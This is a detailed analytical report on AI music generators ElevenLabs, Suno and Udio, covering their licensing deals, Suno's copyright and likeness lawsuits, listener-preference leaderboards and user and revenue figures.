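ElevenLabs had licensing deals in place when it entered AI music. Music Business Worldwide wrote in April 2026, when the iPhone app came out, that this set the company apart from Suno and Udio. However, the best-known deals were for a model that didn't exist yet. In its August 2025 press release, ElevenLabs said that artists and songwriters represented by Merlin and Kobalt would help develop Eleven Music Pro, planned for the following months. For the model it launched that day, it credited only "a range of partners".

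Two of the early partners are known. Music Business Worldwide reported at the time that ElevenLabs had a training agreement with SourceAudio that gave it access to millions of pre-cleared songs. ElevenLabs had also signed Landr, a music production and distribution platform, according to the Billboard article that Radio X republished. On launch day, Staniszewski told Bloomberg that there were other partners the press release didn't mention, but he didn't name them.

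Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* reports that ElevenLabs trained the first model on production music, which composers write for advertisements, television and online video. Production music is plentiful and easy to license, but much of it is instrumental and meant to play behind a voice-over, so ElevenLabs had good reason to want Kobalt's and Merlin's songs as well.

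ElevenLabs named its later models Music v2 and v2.5 rather than Eleven Music Pro, so it is unclear which model was first trained on Kobalt's and Merlin's music, or whether the app's model in April had been trained on any of it. At the end of that month, Cournoyer referred to "our fully licensed music model", but that description would also fit a model trained only on production music.

### What the Kobalt, Merlin and Believe deals cover

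Kobalt's deal is the best documented because journalists obtained the messages Kobalt sent its clients. Songwriters have to opt in. Even then, a song qualifies only if Kobalt controls all the mechanical rights (the rights to reproduce the composition) and a Merlin member has cleared the recording.

Those conditions exclude a lot of music. A song by two writers with different publishers doesn't qualify, and neither does one written entirely by Kobalt's clients but recorded for Universal. Kobalt expected to relax the second condition as ElevenLabs licensed more labels.

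Publishers, which represent songwriters, and record labels each get about half of the royalties ElevenLabs pays. On streaming services, publishers typically get around 25% and labels 75%. Kobalt also secured a most-favoured-nation clause, which automatically raises its terms to match any better ones that ElevenLabs gives a label.

ElevenLabs also accepted limits on what the model may produce. Kobalt told its songwriters that there would be "no identifiable soundalikes" and that an outside company would detect and block copyrighted material in the model's output.

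The deal applies worldwide and lasts two years. If it began when the companies announced it, it will end in August 2027. The published accounts don't cover what happens then to a model trained on the songs. ElevenLabs can't simply delete a song from a trained model, so unless the contract lets it keep using the model, it would have to renew the licence or train a new model.

Less is known about Merlin's agreement. A source told Billboard that it has similar safeguards and payment structure, and Merlin's members also choose whether to take part. Merlin says it represents 15% of the recorded music market, but ElevenLabs has rights only to the recordings whose owners opted in. Under the original rules, Kobalt also had to control the underlying songs.

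Believe, the third partner, confirmed its licence on 30 April 2026. Music Business Worldwide reported no terms, so the size of the catalogue, the payments and how much say artists had are unknown. On the same day, Believe announced that it and TuneCore would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms. The licence therefore helped ElevenLabs' users as well as its researchers, because users could still release tracks on Spotify through either company.

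Together, these sources probably provided much less music than Suno started with. Kobalt says it handles over a million songs. Even if all of them qualified, that would be a small fraction of the tens of millions of recordings that Suno said in 2024 it had trained its model on. SourceAudio has millions more songs, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

### How far anyone can check

ElevenLabs named some of its licensors, but its press release and the reports on its deals don't list the songs or give the number of recordings. Billboard couldn't determine which songs would be included.

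The licensors' statements are some evidence of where the training music came from. Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, called ElevenLabs "committed to sourcing data directly from rightsholders". He had just signed a deal with the company, so he had a reason to be complimentary, but a publisher would also have good reason to object if it found its songs in the data without permission. Universal's decision to work with ElevenLabs in September 2026 is also some evidence, but it doesn't prove much about past training, because Universal also made a deal with Udio after suing it for infringement.

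Disclosure laws are of limited help because companies can choose to publish little. Since 1 January 2026, California has required companies to publish information about the datasets behind certain generative AI systems, according to the law firm Weil's guide for businesses, *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). In its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, as it stood in May 2026, Suno listed users' content, records of their activity and "certain other licensed content" among its sources, without naming a licensor.

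Suno's list of sources also left out YouTube, although the company admitted in court a few months later that it had taken training audio from there. The disclosure and the admission may concern different models, but anyone relying on the disclosure would still have gotten the wrong idea of how Suno built its technology. A similar document from ElevenLabs would be worth reading but wouldn't settle where its training music came from.

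The European Union requires makers of general-purpose AI models to provide a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. A model that only makes music may not count as general-purpose.

Musicians could also test a model for unlicensed training by trying to make it reproduce a known song. This works poorly on ElevenLabs' model because the filters that Kobalt demanded are supposed to block those songs. The filters protect songwriters, but they would also hide any signs of such training.

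Lawsuits have been the most reliable way so far to check what a music model was trained on. Universal and Sony learned which of their recordings Suno had used only after they sued and gained access to its training data. ElevenLabs has probably avoided that kind of inspection because it has licences. Its claim about its training data is plausible, and named companies with something to lose support it, but outsiders still can't verify what the dataset contains.

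### Suno's route from lawsuit to licences

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston in June 2024, in a case coordinated by the Recording Industry Association of America. They named 560 recordings as examples because Suno wouldn't tell them what it had trained on. Suno replied that the tens of millions of recordings in its training data presumably included some that the labels owned.

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones, and it accepted limits on downloads. It later signed deals with Believe and with BMG, which is both a label and a publisher. On 9 September 2026, Suno replaced its older models with v6.

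As Constantin pointed out, the agreement with Believe gives artists the most direct role. They can choose to take part in Suno's new products, and songs made on Suno can become eligible for release through Believe and TuneCore.

According to Constantin, the labels get paid from v6's launch, while artists get paid once Suno releases a product that doesn't exist yet. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, had already sued the two labels by June over the money from their AI settlements. So a licence with a label doesn't guarantee that the musicians on its records will be satisfied with their share.

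### What v6 learned from

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data than it used for earlier models. He said v6 draws on music licensed from partners, user data, and what the team has learned about what people want from a music model. He also said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) that the data contains nothing from Universal or Sony.

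Suno says "user data" means users' preferences, not the audio they upload. It records signals of which of a song's two versions the user liked better. If thousands of people who ask for smooth jazz prefer the version with a softer saxophone, Suno can train its next model to generate smooth jazz with softer saxophone.

Constantin objected that Suno names its partners but not which catalogues it used, how much music they contained or how it carried out the training. The omission is serious because the launch depends on the difference between licensed new models and disputed old ones. ElevenLabs does little better, since it has also named licensors without listing their songs.

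Brody called it "the wrong way" to think of the partnerships as a means of acquiring training data, and stressed the new products that Suno and the labels could build together. That may accurately describe Suno's business plans, but it doesn't explain how much of v6's musical ability came from the partners' recordings.

In a new lawsuit on 18 September, Universal and Sony called v6 "fruit of the poisonous tree", a legal phrase for something obtained through an earlier wrong (葉, 2026, *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*). They argue that v6 learned from users' interactions with Suno's older models, and that Suno built those models by copying recordings without permission. They say that training a new model on an infringing model's output disguises the infringement without removing it. Suno replied that it trained v6 on licensed content, community interactions and its team's experience, and that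 it doesn't aim to imitate other people's work.

The dispute partly depends on whether v6 learned only users' general preferences or also learned from recordings that Suno's older models generated. Suno hasn't made this public. Copyright protects particular melodies, words and recordings, but not a general preference for a sound, such as soft saxophones. If Suno kept only preferences of that kind, the labels' argument is weak. But a record of which song a user preferred is of little use without the two songs it compares, and the older models generated those songs. Suno's denial covers audio that users uploaded, not audio its models generated. If v6 also learned from the older models' recordings, the labels have a much stronger case.

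Retiring the old models stops them from making new songs but doesn't undo the copying Suno did to train them, and the lawsuits over that copying continue.

### The cases against Suno

By early December 2026, Suno faced at least nine lawsuits.

| Who sued | Filed | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony | Boston, June 2024 | 560 recordings, and downloading from YouTube | Motions to decide the case due June 2027 |
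| Universal and Sony | Boston, September 2026 | 60,202 more recordings | Suno has asked for a pause |
| GEMA, Germany | Munich | Copyright | Suno lost on 31 July 2026 and may appeal |
| Koda, Denmark | Copenhagen, November 2025 | Copyright | Open |
| SOCAN, Canada | Federal Court, September 2026 | Copyright | Open |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | August 2026 | Copyright | Open |
| Jason Isbell and other artists | Boston, around 1 September 2026 | Names, voices and likenesses | First motion to dismiss denied |
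| Elvis Presley Enterprises and publishers | California, November 2026 | 859 compositions, and Presley's voice | Newly filed |
| Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated | California, November 2026 | 269 compositions, linked to Eminem | Newly filed |

In August 2026, the labels added to their 2024 case a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. On 1 September, Suno admitted that it had used YT-DLP, a free downloading program, to get training audio from YouTube. It made the same admission in the second case on 20 October, according to PayAuthors' summary of the court filing, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno denies that this was illegal and accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

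Suno's main defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that any copying was hidden from the public and was done to make a new product. The labels reply that AI songs dilute the market even when no single song resembles a particular record, and they cite Deezer's figures on AI uploads. Suno could respond that, also according to Deezer, those uploads get a small share of streams.

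Under the YouTube claim, Suno could be liable for how it got the recordings even if a judge decides that training on them was fair use. Suno disputes that the labels have the right to bring this claim, and the court will have to decide whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", the code that guards its audio files, counts as protection under the law.

After seeing Suno's training data, the labels asked to add 61,026 works to the original case. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August and suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one a month later over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

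*Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (Begeek, 2026) reported that the new suit could cost Suno up to $9 billion in damages. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, which comes to $9.03 billion for 60,202 works. The maximum for the 560 recordings in the first case is $84 million. Suno, which investors valued at $5.4 billion in June, could pay the maximum in the first case but not in the new one.

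Courts rarely have to award the maximum. At the usual minimum of $750 a work, the second suit would cost Suno about $45 million. The wide range of possible damages gives both sides a reason to settle before a judge or jury sets the amount.

In June, Tech Times expected a pivotal fair-use decision that summer, but none came. On 30 October, Judge Saylor extended the schedule of the first case, giving the parties until 22 June 2027 to file motions asking him to decide it without a trial. A fair-use ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. On the same day, Suno asked him to pause the second suit until then, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The judge had raised that possibility in August.

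Suno's clearest defeat so far came in Munich, where GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won its case against the company on 31 July. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) called the judgment a landmark. Suno disagrees with it and was considering an appeal in September (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). German law has no general fair-use defence, so the result is a poor guide to what will happen in Boston. It is a more worrying precedent for Suno in Denmark, where GEMA's counterpart, Koda, is suing it under laws closer to Germany's.

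Round Hill may be the hardest opponent to settle with, because the publisher has said it doesn't intend to settle and puts its damages at close to or above $1 billion. Round Hill also sued Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites.

**Names and voices.** Isbell's case is about identity, so licences for recordings may not be a defence. He, David Lowery and two others brought it as a proposed class action on behalf of artists in general. On 24 November, 16 more joined, including The Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). They rely on Illinois's biometric privacy law and on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico that let people control the commercial use of their identity.

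The artists say v6 still responds to their names. In their example, a prompt with "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics, including the accent mark. Suno says its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of the music. If the artists' example is accurate, that conversion failed at least once, because a general description of salsa wouldn't contain Colón's name.

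Judge Angel Kelley denied the motion to dismiss the artists' case against Suno because they had replaced their complaint the day before. She hasn't ruled on the merits of their claims, and Suno can challenge the new complaint too. Houghton reads too much into her decision by treating it as a sign of serious legal danger for Suno.

Presley's representatives accuse Suno of both infringing copyright and simulating his voice in violation of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects people's voices from unauthorised imitation. They and the owners of rights in Eminem's songs filed separate suits on 6 November (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*; Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*). Many of the works in the Presley suit are other people's songs, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again".

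None of the American court orders reported since September decides whether Suno's training was lawful.

### Udio's settlements and unfinished platform

Udio settled earlier than Suno and made more concessions. Universal dropped its lawsuit in October 2025 and Warner did the same in November, both in return for licensing deals for a new platform. In January 2026, Udio also signed a deal with Merlin, whose members can choose to license their recordings for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio strikes AI licensing deal with Merlin*.

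Sony hasn't settled with Udio either. In June, Tech Times listed Sony's cases against both start-ups as unresolved. A month later, Sony filed a second suit in New York over thousands of recordings after a court refused to let it expand its first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. Law360's public summary doesn't name the defendant, but it is almost certainly Udio, which the labels sued in New York in 2024. Sony did the same in Boston two months later.

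Udio's users lost their downloads in the autumn of 2025 to make way for a licensed platform that Udio planned to launch in 2026. In July 2026, Advanced Television reported that Sanchez was still referring to Udio's "rapidly growing catalog of AI-generated music". In September, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) still described the Universal platform as under development.

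### Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs

Universal chose ElevenLabs for a similar project on 10 September 2026. ElevenLabs is building a remix platform where fans will also be able to make mashups. A fan could combine the vocals of one Universal song with the rhythm of another if both artists had agreed to take part.

The companies also promise "personalized vocal experiences" but don't explain what those are. They might include birthday messages performed in an artificial version of a singer's voice. ElevenLabs' experience with synthetic speech would be useful for that.

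The agreement lasts several years and also includes tools for Universal's artists. ArtistDirect reported that, as of September, the platform had no name or release date. The companies promise fair compensation but haven't given a formula.

The platform planned under the Universal deal will be separate from the ElevenMusic app, and ElevenLabs doesn't say in its announcement that Universal's recordings will train the model behind ElevenMusic. Users still can't remix famous Universal songs in the app.

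It makes sense for Universal to keep the platforms separate. ElevenMusic lets anyone generate an original song and save it as a file, and Universal has objected to AI songs that compete with its artists' records. Remixes of Universal's catalogue keep fans listening to artists who can be paid for the remixes. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, described such agreements as a way for labels to turn AI companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers, and as a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious if they play with it.

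Kobalt may benefit as well. If Universal negotiated better terms and Kobalt's most-favoured-nation clause extends to the new platform, ElevenLabs would have to raise Kobalt's share to match. When the clause became public in 2025, Music Business Worldwide suggested that it might put off large labels that wanted more than half of the royalties. Universal made a deal anyway, though the separate platform may have allowed different terms.

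Besides partnering with ElevenLabs, Universal works with Udio and has licensing deals with Spotify, Nvidia and the AI music company Klay.

### Whether licences still set ElevenLabs apart

In August 2025, ElevenLabs had licences, while its two main competitors, Suno and Udio, were facing lawsuits. By the time ElevenMusic launched in April 2026, Suno had settled with Warner, and Udio had deals with Universal, Warner and Merlin. Since September, all three companies have each had licences from at least one major label.

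| Rights holders | ElevenLabs | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Licence for a separate platform, not yet released | Suing | Settled; platform in development |
| Sony | No deal announced by September | Suing | Unsettled |
| Warner | No deal announced by September | Settled; partner in v6 | Settled; licence for the planned platform |
| Others include | Merlin, Kobalt, Believe, SourceAudio | BMG, Believe | Merlin |

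Suno may have more impressive licences than ElevenMusic for the models people can use today. Warner worked with Suno on v6, whereas no major label has announced a licence for the model in ElevenMusic. If training on well-known records helps a model make better pop songs, this probably favours Suno, although Suno hasn't disclosed how much of Warner's music it used.

ElevenLabs still has a cleaner licensing history. Suno's licences cover its new models, but it could owe billions of dollars for the old ones, and Universal and Sony are trying to extend their case to v6. If they succeed, a court might restrict v6, or Suno might have to put its users through a second change of models. A musician who relies on the same tool for years has some reason to prefer a company that licensed its music first.

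The difference matters less to distributors than it did. In April, Believe accepted ElevenLabs' licences and rejected Suno's songs, but it now works with both companies. For most people who make songs for fun, training licences have never affected what they hear, and download terms matter far more.

Kobalt's songwriters and Merlin's members had to opt in before ElevenLabs could train on their work. Believe's artists can choose whether to join Suno's new products, but Suno hasn't said whether they or Warner's artists had a choice about their music being used to train v6.

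The value of ElevenLabs' early licences will also depend on the fair-use ruling in Boston. If the court finds that Suno needed permission, ElevenLabs will have avoided a very large bill. If it finds that the training was fair use, ElevenLabs will have paid for permission that American law didn't require, and its competitors will have less reason to renew their own licences. Kobalt's two-year deal with ElevenLabs probably runs out in August 2027, within weeks of the last motions in that case, so the two companies may have to negotiate the next one before the court rules.

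## Listener ratings and user numbers

The best evidence on how the songs sound comes from blind pairwise tests. Listeners hear two songs made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer.

### How votes become a score

Researchers can estimate how often listeners prefer each model's songs by collecting thousands of votes on many prompts, with the models paired in different combinations. A single vote is weak evidence, since a listener may pick a jazz song just because they like saxophones.

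The usual method, called Bradley-Terry, gives every model a number and assumes that the gap between two models' numbers determines the odds of one beating the other. It picks the numbers that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters never compared directly, as long as voters compared both with some of the same other models.

Researchers often convert the results to the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the standard version of that scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

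1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time, rising to 64% with a 100-point lead and 76% with a 200-point lead.

A score can be compared only with others on the same leaderboard, because someone has to give one model an arbitrary score, often 1000, and set the rest relative to it.

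### ElevenLabs' and Suno's current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has tested the music models that Suno and ElevenLabs released in September 2026. As of 3 November, its *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* ranked 13 models on songs with vocals. Suno's models were first and second, and ElevenLabs' Music v2.5 was seventh.

The last column of this table applies the Elo formula to the scores.

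| Model | Score | 95% interval | Samples | Expected wins against Music v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126–1162 | 3,037 | 68% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114–1150 | 3,151 | 66% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084–1120 | 3,107 | 62% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 1045–1081 | 3,097 | 57% |
| Google Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 1033–1069 | 3,164 | 55% |
| Google Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 1030–1066 | 3,158 | 55% |
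| ElevenLabs Music v2.5 | 1016 | 998–1034 | 3,220 | |
| ElevenLabs Music v2 | 1002 | 984–1020 | 3,259 | 48% |
| ElevenLabs' first model | 999 | 981–1017 | 3,214 | 48% |

Suno v6 clearly leads Music v2.5. Even if v6's true score were at the bottom of its interval and v2.5's at the top, listeners would still choose v6 about 63% of the time. But ElevenLabs' song would win roughly one comparison in three, so someone who tries each service once could easily prefer ElevenMusic.

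The v6-mini result matters more to people who don't pay, because that is the model Suno gives free users. It scored almost as well as v6. The free version of ElevenMusic runs ElevenLabs' best model, which loses to v6-mini, Suno's lightest model, about two times in three.

Suno also returns two songs for each request, while a free ElevenMusic user gets one. If a listener picked a favourite from all three, ElevenMusic's song would have about a 20% chance of being chosen under the same formula. The real chance is probably a little higher, because Suno's two songs come from the same prompt and model and may have the same faults.

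ElevenLabs' progress looks small on this test. Mulliner called v2.5 "a meaningful step up in quality", but it is only 14 points ahead of v2, and their intervals overlap. A gap that size would mean v2.5 winning 52% of comparisons with v2. Music v2, which ElevenLabs had promoted partly for its better singing, is level with the original model from August 2025. The newer models may have improved in ways this test doesn't measure, such as editing a single section.

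Four of the six models ahead of v2.5 come from companies other than Suno. Mureka belongs to the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, and its latest model is closer to Suno than any model from ElevenLabs or Google.

Udio isn't on the leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis doesn't say why. It chooses models by their importance in the industry and their performance, and it typically tests those available through an API. Udio would also be hard to include because it doesn't let users download songs from its website.

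### Short prompts and ten seconds of listening

According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company generates one track per prompt, about three minutes long where the model allows it. It then adjusts the tracks to a similar loudness, because people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings, and converts them all to the same MP3 format. The conversion would remove any advantage from ElevenMusic's lossless files.

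Anyone can vote on the Artificial Analysis website, but the score counts only votes from evaluators the company has vetted. This stops a music company's fans from pushing up its ranking, although outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators' tastes resemble those of ordinary users.

Evaluators must hear at least ten seconds of each track before they vote. Artificial Analysis says this keeps them from judging on a first impression, but ten seconds of a three-minute song may be only the introduction. An evaluator who stops there won't notice if the singer's voice changes in the second verse or the song lacks a proper ending. The test therefore probably measures sound and style better than it measures whether a long song stays coherent.

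The models also have to write their own lyrics, as they do for many users, but this makes the test less relevant to a songwriter who already has lyrics. It could also put the ElevenMusic app at a slight disadvantage, because in May the app let users choose between outside language models for the lyrics, and the songs in the test may not have had that help.

Short prompts may also hurt ElevenLabs' rating, because its model fills gaps with average choices. Artificial Analysis uses a curated set of prompts plus some that users submit, which are limited to 200 characters. A developer who writes a full composition plan might get better music than the tracks behind the model's 1016 rating, though Suno's users can write detailed prompts too.

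The overall score also averages across many kinds of music. Artificial Analysis publishes separate rankings for genres with enough votes, and the jazz ranking is a better starting point for someone who makes only jazz.

### Older tests, including Udio

*YuE2* (2026) introduced a research model that plans a melody and chords before it generates audio. The model's developers asked expert listeners to compare it with Mureka 9 and five Suno models, from v4.5 to v6 and v6-wild. This is the most recent academic test to include Suno v6, but it doesn't include ElevenLabs or Udio.

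The experts preferred YuE2's audio quality to that of all six competitors, but preferred its songs overall in only two of the six comparisons. YuE2's developers, who had no reason to favour Suno, also tried generating eight versions of each song and entering the best one, but the experts still preferred Suno v6's songs overall.

Artificial Analysis also ranks instrumentals, but on 23 September its *Instrumental Leaderboard* didn't yet include Suno v6 or Music v2.5. Suno's previous model, v5.5, had 1171 points and Music v2 had 1050, each with a margin of 14 or 15, so v5.5 would have won about two in three comparisons with Music v2. Music v2 was 48 points ahead of ElevenLabs' first model, a real improvement that doesn't show up in the vocal rankings. Perhaps v2's instrumentals improved without its vocals improving much, but the two leaderboards used different voters, so this is only a guess.

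Music v2 scores 1050 on Artificial Analysis's instrumental leaderboard and 1002 on its vocal leaderboard. Artificial Analysis set a different model at 1000 on each, Google's Lyria 2 for instrumentals and MiniMax Music 3.0 for vocals, so the lower vocal score doesn't mean that Music v2 is worse at songs with singing.

*Music Arena* (2025) describes an academic project separate from Artificial Analysis' similarly named voting site, the Music Arena. Anyone can generate music for free on the project's website in exchange for saying which of two results they prefer. The researchers argue that ordinary listening studies are unrealistic because participants judge music they never asked for. On their site, people type prompts for music they want, so the votes should better reflect everyday use.

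The project's drawback is its small size. *TuneJury* (2026), which presents software for predicting listeners' choices, puts the full collection at 3,060 pairs. The samples for all 13 models on Artificial Analysis' vocal leaderboard add up to 41,542, or nearly 20,800 votes if each vote is counted once for each of the two models in it.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) used 1,340 of the academic project's pairs, from votes cast up to December 2025. Suno v5 and v4.5-plus ranked near the top for preference, and the researchers observed that Suno's lead over other commercial models was shrinking for songs with vocals. Suno has since retired both models, so these results are historical, as are any about Udio's sound.

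In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), listeners ranked Suno v3.5 first with a Bradley-Terry score of 1.184, ahead of Suno v3 (0.958) and Udio (0.577). These scores use a different scale from Elo. Under their usual interpretation, listeners would have preferred Suno v3.5 to Udio about 65% of the time. Listeners also preferred all three to tracks from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of music by human artists.

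Suno has released several generations of models since v3.5. Udio had an early reputation for sound quality, and in October 2026 Roques still recommended it to people who care most about that. The recommendation may be right, but the current blind tests neither support nor contradict it.

### Songs generated

Users of ElevenLabs' web tool made nearly 14 million songs between August 2025 and March 2026, before the ElevenMusic app existed, or just under 2 million a month. By October, people were making more than a million a month on ElevenMusic. The later figure covers only ElevenMusic, so the difference doesn't show that use fell.

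Suno's output is far larger. Its users were making around 7 million songs a day in September 2025, according to The Statesman. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) gave the same number in July 2026 without a date, so it was probably ten months old by then.

At that rate, Suno's users made as many songs in two days as ElevenLabs' users made in more than seven months. They would match a month of ElevenMusic's output in about three and a half hours. Halving Suno's total is fairer, because Suno makes two songs per request, but the ratio is still more than a hundred to one. The gap today could be wider or narrower, since the Suno figure is a year older than the ElevenMusic one.

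A small number of users can make a large number of songs. Fewer than 7,000 people using the free plan's full allowance of 150 songs a month could make a million songs in a month. If they averaged ten songs each, it would take 100,000 people. ElevenLabs hasn't said which number is closer to ElevenMusic's actual user count.

According to Suno, people played 20 million minutes of music a day on its service in September 2025. That is less than three minutes for each new song, or about enough to play each one once. Some songs get many plays, so many others must get none, except perhaps from their makers. The total doesn't include plays of downloaded songs elsewhere.

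Amy Wu Martin, whose firm Menlo Ventures invested in Suno, doesn't see this as a problem. She makes songs for her son and told Lazarus that the service's appeal is "single-player creation and consumption", meaning people enjoy making music without needing an audience. Her firm profits if she is right, but Suno's listening figures fit her description well.

Suno is also trying to attract listeners, with a feed for discovering other people's songs and a short-video feature called Hooks. Contrary Research describes the company as building one platform for making music, streaming it and socialising around it.

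### Subscribers and revenue

Suno's chief executive reported two million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue in a LinkedIn post on 25 February 2026, according to Music In Africa's *Suno reports two million paid subscribers, $300m in annual revenue*. These are the company's latest public subscriber and revenue figures. Its annual recurring revenue was $50 million at the start of 2025 and $140 million at the end of that September, according to The Statesman.

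Wu Martin said in July that Suno had grown fourfold since Menlo's investment the previous autumn. Lazarus doesn't say what quadrupled. If it was revenue, Suno would have been earning at a rate of around $800 million a year, far more than it has announced, so Wu Martin may have meant something else.

All these figures are from before September, when Suno limited its subscribers' downloads and replaced its models, so they can't show whether people cancelled because of the changes.

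A data breach provides some outside evidence about Suno's claim of more than 100 million users. Suno confirmed the breach in July, and the leaked data contained more than 55 million unique email addresses, according to Varvaris (2026), in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*. The leak may not have included every account, and some people have more than one address, so the two numbers needn't match. But the leak makes it very likely that tens of millions of people have signed up. The data included only tens of thousands of purchase records, too few to test the claim of 2 million subscribers.

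ElevenLabs hasn't announced comparable figures for ElevenMusic. Its total revenue is similar to Suno's, but that revenue came from the company's whole range of products before the app existed, so it doesn't show how ElevenMusic is doing.

Udio is even harder to measure because there doesn't seem to be a public count of its current users, subscribers or songs. It had about 25 employees at the start of 2026, while Contrary Research listed 461 at Suno in August. A difference that large suggests Suno has more customers, though staff numbers are a poor substitute for user numbers.

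### App-store ratings and Android

According to *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, by early November 2026 Suno had 389,949 ratings averaging 4.9 stars on Apple's American App Store and 2,631,306 reviews averaging 4.8 stars on Google Play. It had gained 5,883 App Store ratings in the previous week, so new users were apparently still joining two months after the download limits.

ElevenMusic's iPhone app averaged 4.33 stars from 31 ratings around June, two months after launch. AppGoblin, a site that tracks mobile apps, estimated that it had about 1,600 installs and 469 monthly users. The site also estimated the app's revenue at under $10,000 a month, which would mean at most about 1,000 subscribers paying $9.99 a month through Apple.

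These numbers are small for a company worth $11 billion, but they are rough estimates from the app's first weeks. Seventeen of the 31 ratings had arrived in the latest week, so the app was growing from a very small base. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with the song count from October. Even if all 469 users had subscribed to Pro and used the original quota of 500 songs, they would have made fewer than 235,000 songs a month. Either the app grew a lot over the summer, most people use the website, or AppGoblin's estimate was much too low.

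ElevenMusic's figures are easy to confuse with the more flattering ones for ElevenLabs' main voice app. Tools.us.org's *ElevenLabs Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists 24,232 ratings for the voice app on the American App Store and 275,356 reviews on Google Play. These come from people who mostly wanted speech, so they aren't evidence about ElevenMusic.

ElevenMusic has no Android app, so it has no Google Play reviews. ElevenLabs lists only an iOS app and the website on its help page, and Roques confirmed in October that Android users have to use a browser. Udio also has an app for the iPhone and iPad but none for Android. Suno has apps for both systems.

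ElevenMusic's lack of an Android app seems to be a serious gap, judging by Suno's audience. Suno has nearly seven times as many reviews on Google Play as ratings on the American App Store. Apple counts ratings country by country, and Google's total may cover more of the world, so Android users don't necessarily outnumber iPhone users by that much, but they are still a large part of Suno's audience. ElevenLabs already has an Android app for its voice products, so it could presumably make one for music.

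At launch, ElevenMusic's App Store listing included the iPad, newer Macs and the Vision Pro headset, and the app was available in English, German, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

### Why the numbers can't stand in for each other

App-store figures can give more weight to someone who uses a music service less. A person who installs Suno's app, gives it five stars after one song and never opens it again adds an install and a rating. Someone who spends an evening on ElevenMusic's website making five versions of a birthday song adds five songs to the company's total, but no app install, rating or subscriber.

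| Measure | ElevenMusic | Suno | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs made | Over 1 million a month, October 2026 | About 7 million a day, September 2025 | How many people made them, and whether anyone listened |
| App Store ratings | 31, around June 2026 | 389,949 in the US, November 2026 | Website users, and everyone who didn't leave a rating |
| App installs | About 1,600, around June 2026 (estimate) | No comparable figure | Website users, and whether people kept the app |
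| People who have ever used it | Not announced | Over 100 million, February 2026 | Whether they came back |
| Paying subscribers | Not announced | 2 million, February 2026 | Free users |

Subscriber counts are the best measure of how many people value a service enough to pay, but they also depend on the free plan. ElevenMusic's free plan is more generous with models and downloads than Suno's, so satisfied users have less reason to pay. A low subscriber count would therefore be weaker evidence of failure for ElevenMusic than for Suno.

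Apps collect more ratings the longer they are available, which favours Suno. Weekly gains make a fairer comparison. Suno gained 5,883 ratings in a week in November, while ElevenMusic gained 17 in a week around June. Star ratings are less useful for judging the music, because people also rate an app for crashes, prices and ease of use. ElevenMusic had only 31 ratings, so ten more five-star ones would have raised its average from 4.33 to about 4.5.

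### Google and Spotify

Google is slightly ahead of ElevenLabs on the vocal leaderboard. Its Flow Music service runs on Lyria 3 Pro, which listeners would prefer to Music v2.5 about 55% of the time. Few people would notice the difference in everyday use. Flow Music's cheapest plan also costs less than ElevenMusic Pro, so ElevenLabs can't justify its higher price with better sound and has to rely on its download terms, editing tools or community.

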